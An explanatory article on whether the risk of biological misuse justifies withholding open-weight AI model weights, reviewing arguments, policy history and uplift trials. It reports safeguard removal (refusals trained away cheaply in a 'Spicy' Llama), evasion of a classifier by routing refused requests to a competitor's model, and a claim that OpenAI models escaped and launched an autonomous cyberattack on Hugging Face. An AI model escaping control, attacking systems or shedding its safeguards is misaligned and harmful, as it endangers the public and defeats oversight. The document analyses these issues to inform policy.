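# Biological misuse as the main justification for restricting open-weight AI models

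## The argument for withholding model weights, and its parts

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have disputed whether developers should keep publishing the parameters of their most capable models. One recurring argument against publishing them is that someone might use a downloaded model to help turn a virus or bacterium into a weapon, and the developer would be unable to detect or stop this.

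### What a developer publishes

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set them through training, in which software works through an enormous body of examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. The weights therefore contain what the model has learned. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research on AI risks, but the resulting weights are stored in files that are cheap to copy.

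People often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are, because most developers don't release the training data or training code. The distinction matters little for misuse, since the weights are enough to run and modify the model.

A closed model is available only through its developer's service. An app or program sends each request to the developer's computers, which run the model and return the answer. The developer can therefore log or refuse any request, close an account, or correct a fault for all users at once.

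Publishing the weights ends that arrangement. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) describes five properties that distinguish open models and give rise to both their benefits and their risks. First, more people gain access, even when the developer tries to limit it. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in early 2023, and somebody leaked the weights about a week later. Second, users can run the model on their own machines, so a hospital need not send patient records to an outside company. Third, users can fine-tune the model by training it further on material they choose, whether to improve its handling of a minority language or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Fourth, the developer cannot monitor how the model is used, though a cloud company that hosts it for customers may still be able to do some monitoring.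 Fifth, the developer cannot take the model back. A site such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but copies on private disks remain.

Developers have almost no control over a model once they release its weights. Their control over closed models is greater but still imperfect, because users get round refusals with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaking, and a thief could steal the weights.

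### Uplift and marginal risk

Biological uplift, as used here, is how much using an AI model increases a person's ability to do harmful biological work. If two equally skilled people bake a soufflé from the same cookbook, and one also has a pastry chef on the telephone, the chef's uplift is the difference between the two soufflés. That difference may be large, or there may be none if the cookbook was already clear or the real problem is a broken oven.

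Company policies and laws usually group biological weapons under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which can make it unclear which of the four is at issue. In 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's CBRN threshold. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) points out in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* that the worry was specifically about biological weapons.

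Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what the internet, books and already available models make possible. A release adds next to nothing if people can already get the same help elsewhere, but a great deal if it gives them a dangerous capability they couldn't otherwise get. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an open model that supplies biological information already on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk.

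They propose six steps for working the quantity out:

1. Name the threat exactly, including who would attack, with what resources and by what means. A lone amateur and a state laboratory are separate threats.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist. For biology these include checks by DNA manufacturers on what customers order.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains.
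5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

How much risk an open model adds depends on the baseline. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) counted a risk as marginal only if it went beyond the risks from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from open models already in circulation. A new model might offer much more than a search engine but almost nothing beyond an open model released a month earlier. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe models does not by itself make it wise to distribute another.

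The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies a weakness in judging each release by the risk it adds. Each may add an acceptably small amount while the total grows large. If every developer measures its model against the latest one published, each release also raises the baseline for the next, and no single decision looks like a mistake. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework also covers only known kinds of misuse and has no way to weigh a release's risks against its benefits, so it cannot settle by itself whether to publish.

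### Five premises

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave an early and full statement of the general case for restriction in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) argued for the biological version in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. The biological argument depends on all five of its premises.

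1. **The model materially raises the chance or scale of a biological attack.** If it does not, withholding it prevents no attacks, however easily users can strip its safeguards.
2. **Safeguards do not survive release.** If they do survive, the published model is no more dangerous than a well-guarded closed one, and the developer can publish it.
3. **Withholding keeps the ability from attackers for a meaningful time.** If attackers soon get the same help elsewhere, restriction changes only whose model they use.
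4. **Release cannot be undone.** If a developer could recall a model, it could publish, watch, and withdraw at the first sign of trouble.
5. **The harm averted exceeds what is forgone.** If it does not, restriction does more damage than it prevents, even with everything else in the argument true.

Gopal and colleagues state their claim about safeguards most strongly. They argue that however well a developer trains a future model to refuse, anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. That reasoning applies to refusals because the model still has the underlying knowledge. It applies less directly to data filtering, where the developer removes hazardous material before training so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model that material, which is a different and possibly harder task.

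Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, and other reporters have covered the policy fight, but the premise about time has also had a formal treatment. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, starts from the observation that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable one. Suppose that people of some kind, shut out of the model, find an adequate substitute at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year. The probability that one of them still has none after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the model would give that person a capability worth $q$, then publishing it today adds

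$$q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

to the capability the person can expect to have at that date. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, an average wait of about a year, and 0.70 for defenders, an average wait of about seventeen months. Two years on, publication has added 15 per cent of $q$ for the attackers and 25 per cent for the defenders. For an opportunist with no other route, $\lambda$ is close to zero and publication adds nearly the whole of $q$.

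The formula treats each actor's search as separate, so it leaves out what happens when a rival company publishes an equally capable model. Everyone, including amateurs, then gets access on the same day, and the first company's restraint no longer delays anyone. This weakens the support the formula appears to give the biological argument, which usually concerns amateurs whom AI would raise to a level that only trained people reach now.

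The argument also faces a tension over who the attacker is. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI helped to write, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill. They infer that the risk from those models lies mainly with well-resourced actors, but Commey expects these actors to find substitutes soonest. The argument therefore seems to need an attacker who can use the model but can't get another, and such people may well exist. Tse and colleagues also note that one skilled person can strip a model's safeguards and pass the altered copy to many others, who then need less skill. The largest models would still require costly hardware.

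Hardly anyone disputes that release is irreversible. Tse and colleagues call this an asymmetry because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Irreversibility alone is a reason for care over any release, and it becomes a stronger reason only as the danger in the first premise becomes more likely.

Greenblatt's position shows how someone can accept the first premise and reject the last. Greenblatt guesses that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where only well-guarded closed models had that ability. Most of that figure comes from a small added chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. Yet Greenblatt thinks that people worried about still larger dangers should not campaign against such releases. Open weights help outside researchers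 study how to keep AI under human control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt judges that the resulting reduction in the risk of an AI takeover probably outweighs the expected deaths, but declines to campaign for release because the death toll is large and the benefit uncertain. A reader who thinks a takeover is much less likely would conclude that the deaths outweigh the benefit.

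In defense of the last premise, Seger and colleagues argue that developers can give vetted researchers and auditors special access to a closed model, and so recover many of the benefits of openness at less risk. On that view, society loses only the benefits that no such arrangement can replace. They acknowledge that the alternatives also have shortcomings.

### Four kinds of restriction

People who accept all five premises may still want quite different things, and much of the public quarrel comes from running them together.

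A government can ban publishing weights or using them, but only a ban on publishing fits the biological argument. In July 2026, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), parts of the US administration were considering measures that would in effect stop American companies from using Chinese open models. Such measures would leave the weights online for anyone planning an attack. A ban on publishing a whole class of models is the hardest conclusion to defend, because the premises have to hold across the class for as long as the ban lasts.

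A delay means publishing later, perhaps in steps, and is worthwhile only if something useful happens in the meantime. The standard example is OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 in 2019. Seger and colleagues are closer to this position than their critics sometimes acknowledge. They wrote that some models would be too risky to open "at least initially", but might become safe to publish once defences improved.

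Mandatory testing laws require developers to have a model tested before release, and the result determines whether they can release it. For an open model, the tests have to include malicious fine-tuning, which is further training meant to make the model as harmful as possible, because an attacker could do the same after release. Someone can support this requirement while doubting that any present model is dangerous. But the rule needs a consequence for models that fail, which is a delay or a ban. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* proposes a version in which models must pass to gain access to the market. Dahlkamp and colleagues described a much weaker plan in August 2026, a voluntary White House review that exempted open models.

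Finally, a developer may decide to withhold its model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Seger and colleagues report that both competitive concerns and fear of misuse lay behind such decisions at the large laboratories. A developer can also delay release, as OpenAI did in July 2025 when it postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, cites that delay as evidence that release depends on each developer's own judgement. These decisions require no law, but they don't bind competitors, so any protection may last only until a competitor releases a similar model.

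### From 2023 to July 2026

The dispute took its present shape in 2023, when Meta published Llama 2 and the papers by Seger and Gopal and their colleagues appeared within weeks of each other. Gopal and colleagues wanted liability laws that would hold developers responsible for catastrophic misuse of weights they had released. That year President Biden ordered a federal study of the subject. NTIA delivered it in July 2024, recommending that the government monitor open models without mandating restrictions but leaving room for later limits if the evidence changed. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, the same month DeepSeek released R1 and brought open models close to the leading closed ones. OpenAI published gpt-oss that August. On 16 July 2026, China's Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than its American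 rivals. Within days there were reports of possible American bans, and Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering its own export restrictions. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, 77 organisations signed a letter on 24 July defending open weights. On 27 July Moonshot put Kimi K3's weights online, and Anthropic, which had not signed the letter, denied ever seeking a ban and called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

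## How much weight biology carries beside other risks

If AI turned out to be useless for making biological weapons, some people who want to withhold model weights would have almost nothing left to argue, while others would barely need to change their case. Five documents written between 2023 and 2026 show the range. Seger and colleagues argue for restriction on general grounds, and Gopal and colleagues argue for it on biological grounds. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) recommends monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), makes no policy recommendations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a ban in a statement published on 27 July 2026.

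The table's last column is a judgement about what would remain of each conclusion if everyone agreed that AI gives no real help with biological weapons and nothing else changed.

| Document | Risks named, in order | Place of biology | What survives without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seger and colleagues, 2023 | Summary: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, misinformation, surveillance. Detailed list: influence operations, surveillance, scams, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | First in the summary, last of five in the detailed list | Most of it. Some future models would still be too risky to open at first, mainly because of cyberattacks |
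| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | Pandemic viruses and other biological weapons | The only risk tested | A design for a liability law, without evidence that anyone needs it |
| NTIA, 2024 | Under public safety: CBRN weapons, then cyberattacks. Other chapters cover society, competition and geopolitics | Part of the first public safety risk | All of it: monitor, and keep restrictions in reserve |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Misuse: fake content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons. Then malfunctions, then effects on jobs and human autonomy | Last of four kinds of misuse | All the findings on open weights, which don't single out biology |
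| Amodei's statement for Anthropic, 2026 | Authoritarian power, then misuse (cyberattacks, biological attacks) and misaligned models | Within the second concern, after cyberattacks | All three policy proposals, though one loses some of its support |

### Severity and track record

Seger and colleagues put biological and chemical weapons first in their summary and last in their detailed list, apparently because the two lists are ordered by different criteria. The summary covers extreme risks, which they define as significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. They cite tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as a guide to scale, and few misuses of a chatbot could cause that much harm. The detailed list runs roughly from misuse already happening in 2023, such as propaganda and fraud, to misuse for which there was only tentative evidence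 from tests.

Bengio and colleagues follow much the same order, with biology last. Yet they report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Concern about biology has changed what companies do, although there has been no known catastrophe. Biology is prominent because the worst case would be so bad, even though the historical record is slight. The Global Terrorism Database lists 209,706 attacks over fifty years, of which 36 were biological, and the median death toll of the biological attacks was zero.

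Without biology, Seger and colleagues would need another example of extreme harm, most obviously cyberattacks on power grids or financial systems. The rest of their reasoning does not involve biology. For example, they argue that flaws in AI models are harder to fix than ordinary software bugs, and that nobody can make other developers install the fix. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a 2026 explainer for policy readers, discusses only biological attack, but its case rests on the developer's loss of control after release, which would matter just as much for hacking or fraud.

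NTIA's conclusion did not depend on biological danger. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter found that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons than the internet did. NTIA added that designing a weapon may not be the hardest part, since producing the pathogen or chemical still takes skill and equipment. It asked future researchers to study the four CBRN risks separately. It was only slightly more worried about cyberattacks, and thought the most likely near-term effect was more phishing and similar deception. But NTIA also saw a weakness in its advice to wait and watch, because evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after someone had built or released the dangerous model.

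### Why biology became the leading example

A pandemic is one of very few ways a handful of people could kill millions. Gopal and colleagues wrote that COVID-19 showed a pandemic virus can be more lethal than any nuclear weapon. Building a nuclear weapon takes close to the resources of a state, but according to an estimate they cite, as many as 30,000 researchers already have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus.

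That estimate makes the danger look large, but it also means that thousands of people with the skills have not used them to kill. The added risk from AI therefore depends on who else would gain those skills. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes this point with the example of the typical American mass shooter, who acts alone and has no particular expertise or resources. A model that could guide such a shooter through the laboratory work would be far more dangerous than one that mostly speeds up trained biologists, who have shown little wish to do harm.

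The other reason is that defence looks slow. Seger and colleagues borrow questions from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe for judging whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. These ask whether either side would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each can use it, how many people will work on a defence, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard the fix is to spread. By these criteria, ordinary software is easier to defend, because a patch usually cures the fault and automatic updates deliver it. A new virus is harder to defend against, because scientists have to develop a vaccine, factories have to make it, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. Gopal and colleagues note that variants of the COVID-19 virus crossed the world in weeks, while countermeasures took more than a year to develop and distribute.

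Attack's advantage over defence depends partly on which defences governments have chosen to build. Bengio and colleagues list several that a country could have in place before any attack, including screening of DNA orders, better disease surveillance, measures to reduce the spread of germs indoors, and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

### The evidence of 2023 and its critics

Gopal and colleagues ran the early experiment most directly aimed at open weights. They recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to pose as openly malicious users trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The team chose that virus because immunity to its modern descendants makes it unlikely to cause another pandemic. Participants questioned the ordinary chat version of Meta's Llama 2 and a version called "Spicy" that other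 developers had retrained not to refuse.

The ordinary model almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the Spicy model nearly always tried to help. Retraining the Spicy model cost about $200, compared with roughly $5 million to train the original. Even so, no participant gathered all the necessary information in the one to three hours allowed, though one came close. Participants lost much of their time to invented citations and other errors. Training the Spicy model further on virology papers, for about another $20, made no appreciable difference.

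This is good evidence that anyone can remove refusals cheaply, but poor evidence that the model made anyone more dangerous, because no group tried the same task with only a search engine. Gopal and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that a model makes the information quicker to find and understand, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. They did not claim that the information was unavailable elsewhere. They also accepted that openly releasing the models of the day arguably did not yet do more harm than good, and made their case about future models.

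The liability law they proposed would cover stolen weights as well as published ones, and any catastrophe above a set size, whoever caused it. Developers would have to insure against this, and their premiums would at first depend on a model's biological ability. Premiums would rise if other routes to catastrophe appeared, so the scheme could outlast the biological premise, but it would have little effect until such a route appeared.

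In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a writer using the name 1a3orn checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models, and concluded that none gave good evidence for the ban. The best were Anthropic's statements about its own tests, based on data that no outsider could see. The rest led back to a single experiment with no control group. There was hardly any independent confirmation, though the long list of references suggested otherwise. Seger and colleagues also rely on Anthropic's word, quoting its view that the effects were "likely small today" but could become serious within two to three years.

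In the online argument that followed, the hackathon's organisers conceded that without a comparison against Google, their paper did not show that existing open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts. They stood by their claim about future models. Some readers thought it reasonable to restrict models temporarily while somebody ran better experiments, and others answered that a study with no control group can't support even that. One sceptic said that electric light and paper also help a weapons maker, and wanted proof that AI helps with weapons more than with everything else. The better reply was to compare how much AI helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

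1a3orn was right about the evidence available in 2023, but the critique is now dated. Researchers have since run controlled trials, with mixed results, so a lack of experiments is no longer enough reason to reject the claim.

### Granting the danger and tolerating release

In June 2025 Greenblatt accepted the biological danger and estimated that open models able to give amateurs significant help would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year. The estimate rests on a guess that such models would raise the yearly chance of a COVID-scale pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. Greenblatt takes COVID-19 to have killed about 30 million people, so an increase of 0.1 points comes to 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about a third of a percentage point, or some allowance for pandemics much worse than COVID-19. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the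 cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights are that large.

Biology is therefore nearly the whole of Greenblatt's case against releasing models at this level. The risk of an AI takeover outweighs it, because Greenblatt puts that risk at roughly 30 per cent and thinks open weights help to reduce it. Rather than campaign against release, people worried about biological misuse should press companies to keep their published safety commitments, test honestly, filter virology out of the training data of open models, and support screening of DNA orders. Greenblatt expects open weights to become a bad idea once models can make AI research progress about one and a half times as fast, or can spread and sustain themselves without human help. Models that greatly speed up research on biological weapons would also strengthen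 the case against release.

Readers questioned both the estimate of deaths and the benefit to safety research. One pointed out that terrorists seldom try to maximise deaths, although they have long had non-biological ways to do so. Greenblatt agreed that would-be bioterrorists are few, but replied that a small number of slightly competent attempts would be enough to support the estimate. Another had found little sign that safety researchers were using the largest open models, since most worked with small ones. If that is still true, developers could publish small models and withhold the largest with little harm to research, which would remove much of Greenblatt's reason for tolerating the deaths.

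### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Amodei was responding to accusations that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the White House adviser David Sacks was among the accusers, and Anthropic's refusal to sign the industry's open letter had added to the suspicion. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but denied that this had ever been his goal.

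His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for lasting military superiority or extreme repression. He argues that open weights are irrelevant to that fear, because the most dangerous model may be trained in secret and given only to China's army and security ministry. His second concern is misuse, in which he includes cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may carry more of this risk, but that stopping American businesses from using them would not reduce it.

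In his July statement, Amodei makes three proposals: keeping advanced chips from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The testing proposal draws most on biology, but cyberattack and alignment risks alone could justify it. It fits the approach he set out in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) of adopting limited rules while people learn whether the evidence supports stronger ones. The statement does not specify what should happen to a model that fails, so it is unclear how far the testing rule would restrict openness in practice.

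Amodei relies on biology most in his reply to the open letter, whose signatories held that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. His only worked example is biological. He worries that capable models may let someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He compares the defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to hurry COVID-19 vaccines into use. Biology is also his stated reason for hoping that China might accept testing, which would have to be global to work. He reasons that preventing AI-made biological weapons is in China's interest too.

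Amodei presents the asymmetry as a worry about future models. It depends on both the attacker's planning and laboratory work becoming fast, and NTIA doubted the laboratory step. Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to answer such questions, but testing can measure only how much a model would help an attacker, not how quickly a country would detect an outbreak and vaccinate its people.

### The move towards cyberattack

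Amodei listed cyberattacks ahead of biological ones, and by July 2026 governments were also giving cyberattacks more attention. The US government had asked Anthropic to restrict access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber abilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*). The US government later had OpenAI limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). The same month the UK AI Security Institute published a study of how far leading open models trail the frontier on cyber tasks (cited in Tse and colleagues).

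Unlike biological misuse, cyberattacks using AI have a record of real incidents. Bengio and colleagues had already found criminals and state-associated attackers using general-purpose AI in their operations. But cyberattacks are less frightening than biological misuse in other ways, since defenders can use the same models to find and patch flaws, and most intrusions kill nobody. The models used in these incidents were also closed, so the government could still ask a company to restrict access.

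## What tests show about biological help from AI models

No known biological attack has depended on an AI model, so the evidence on whether a model would materially raise the chance or scale of one is indirect. Researchers test models with written biology questions, compare people who work with a model to people who work without one, and search developers' records for customers doing worrying research.

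Written questions test whether a model can give correct biological information. A low score is reassuring because the model can't pass on information it lacks, but a high score doesn't show that a person could act on the answers. Trials with people measure biological uplift directly, but only for volunteers and on tasks safe enough for an ethics board to approve. Developers' records of people using models for their own purposes can show who wants help, but they seldom show how much difference the help made or what the user ultimately intended.

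### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The safety classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests were off.

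Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody taught them any biology. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy.

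Four of the 77 people with models finished all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to about 17 per cent.

That range is so wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial could therefore easily have missed a doubling, though an enormous effect is unlikely.

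The secondary results suggest some benefit from the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis added afterwards, the team pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

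The models helped least with the DNA task, where they often suggested wrong sequences and wrong reagents. Model users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but those requests were correct about as often. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, model users became somewhat less confident in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

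The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways because the organisers supplied the laboratory and ingredients, and participants never had to combine the steps into one project. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and use a newer model.

### Better answers at a computer

Models look far more capable on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories, such as troubleshooting an experiment, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. In its standard format, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it picks all the correct ones and no others. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8 per cent in the original 2025 results, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1 per cent.

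The human score was low partly because of the strict marking and partly because of the test conditions. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues as they would in a laboratory. The test supports the claim that models give better advice than a virologist working alone under time pressure, but it doesn't show that models could replace virologists.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether ordinary people could use that knowledge. They gave 57 novices questions and computer tasks from eight collections, including the virology test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the hardest. On the virology test, novices with the internet alone scored 5.1 per cent and novices with models scored 27.7 per cent, slightly better than the experts. Across all the tasks, models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent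 to over 17 per cent. The team's headline figure, that novices became 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio, so it somewhat overstates the change in accuracy.

Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, which suggests that the novices' involvement made the results worse. In the one collection that showed no benefit, the organisers had given participants the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hard part, which was finding the right source. If they are right, some of the uplift elsewhere came from faster searching.

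Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6 per cent of people using models gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. But participants were answering test questions rather than asking for a weapon, and the lack of any sign of trouble is weaker evidence than a successful attempt to get round the safeguards.

Both trials used models of the same generation, so model age can't explain why one found a large effect and the other almost none. Zhang's novices had to produce answers, while Hong's had to produce living cells and working DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly takes the two results as a sign that models may help much more with computer analysis than with physical work.

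### Attack plans marked by specialists

Developers usually ask volunteers to write a plan for an attack and have specialists grade it. These tests cover stages that no laboratory trial could include, such as acquiring materials and releasing the agent, but they don't show whether a plan would work.

Early trials found little evidence that AI models help with biological misuse. The research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with a model from the summer of 2023 and some without, and detected no significant difference in how viable the plans were. In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial that compared people who had GPT-4 with people who didn't, among both students and biologists with doctorates. Both groups did slightly better with the model, and the biologists gained more, but the gains weren't statistically significant.

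Amazon has since run a much larger trial on a model it had not yet released. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 527 non-experts across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains, 139 of them for biology. The biology volunteers had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Each played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Some planned with the model, some planned with ordinary internet search, and some planned without the model and then revised their plans with it the next day. The specialists who marked the plans didn't know which ones had involved the model.

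Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology, which showed the least uplift of the four domains. They did find material uplift for radiological weapons, and Amazon retrained the model in response. The radiological finding makes the biological result more credible, because the method could evidently detect an effect when there was one. But the threshold was high enough that a modest benefit would not have counted as material uplift. The model had to improve both plans written from scratch and revised plans by at least a tenth of the scale on some measure, and the improvement had to remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

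The specialists judged that 19 per cent of the biological plans made with the model contained expert-level instruction. Their lowest average estimates were a 7 per cent chance that those plans would deliver a weapon and a 2.6 per cent chance that they would cause mass casualties. These low figures are specialists' guesses, but they fit the view that advice is only part of the problem. A measured success rate of 2.6 per cent would still be alarming.

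Anthropic has reported larger effects, especially for trained people. In 2026 it tested biologists with doctorates on scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack. Those using Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. However, the markers judged none of the plans fully viable.

No public trial seems to have compared trained biologists working in a laboratory with and without a model. This is a serious gap, because a biologist could spot the wrong sequences that held back Hong's novices and would know what to ask next. The first people whom models help to do something dangerous may well have some training already, although the case for restriction usually concerns amateurs.

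### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Biologists have long been reassured by the idea that making a pathogen requires tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and struggle to put into words. People who grow cells, for example, learn to tell by eye when the cells are unhealthy. If such skills are essential, a model that only supplies instructions does not remove the main barrier.

Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, December 2025) that this comfort is misplaced. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and to scientists' past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. They use these cases to list what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that a language model can describe each item in words. They also questioned three models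 from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center likewise predicts that language models and open biological software will substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience.

Sceptics can answer that nobody carried out the models' instructions, and that Brent and McKelvey had no comparison group using the internet. Making an explosive is a poor guide to growing a virus, because living cultures become contaminated and die. In Hong's trial, 144 of 153 people failed to complete the three core tasks even with a laboratory and materials provided. A real attacker would also have to find a laboratory and materials, produce enough of the agent and spread it.

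The best reply comes from the same trial, where more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard for novices because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. An attacker could also keep trying for years and would need to succeed only once. Spreading the agent is less of an obstacle if it is contagious, since infected people would pass it on.

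If novices can learn hands-on laboratory skills from videos, a model adds less to what they could already do. Biological attacks are more likely in general when these skills are easy to learn, but that strengthens the case for withholding weights only if models can teach something that videos and published papers can't.

The DNA task is more worrying. Participants struggled partly because models made factual errors, giving them wrong sequences and reagents. Better models should make fewer such errors, and Hong and colleagues say that specialised biology systems already do. That part of the reassuring result may not last, whether or not manual skill remains an obstacle. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, report that AI agents can now take the first steps in operating specialised biological software, which might spare a novice from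 having to learn it.

### What Anthropic found on its own service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic said it knew of no company that had published such evidence from its own platform before. The users were working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and several were on state-backed programmes. None was an amateur trying to make a weapon, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm.

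In one case, somebody sought help with a grant application for research at a military institute into making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests. The platform that had relayed them could already send refused requests to a competitor's model, and its operator returned within days of being banned. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers restricted that work to Anthropic's weakest models, whose help the company judged limited and mostly clerical.

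Stronger models helped where the purpose was more ambiguous. Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The classifier allowed this, partly because the work focused on weakening the virus. It also interfered little with two other projects, on venoms and toxins, because it is mainly designed to keep novices from making known weapons.

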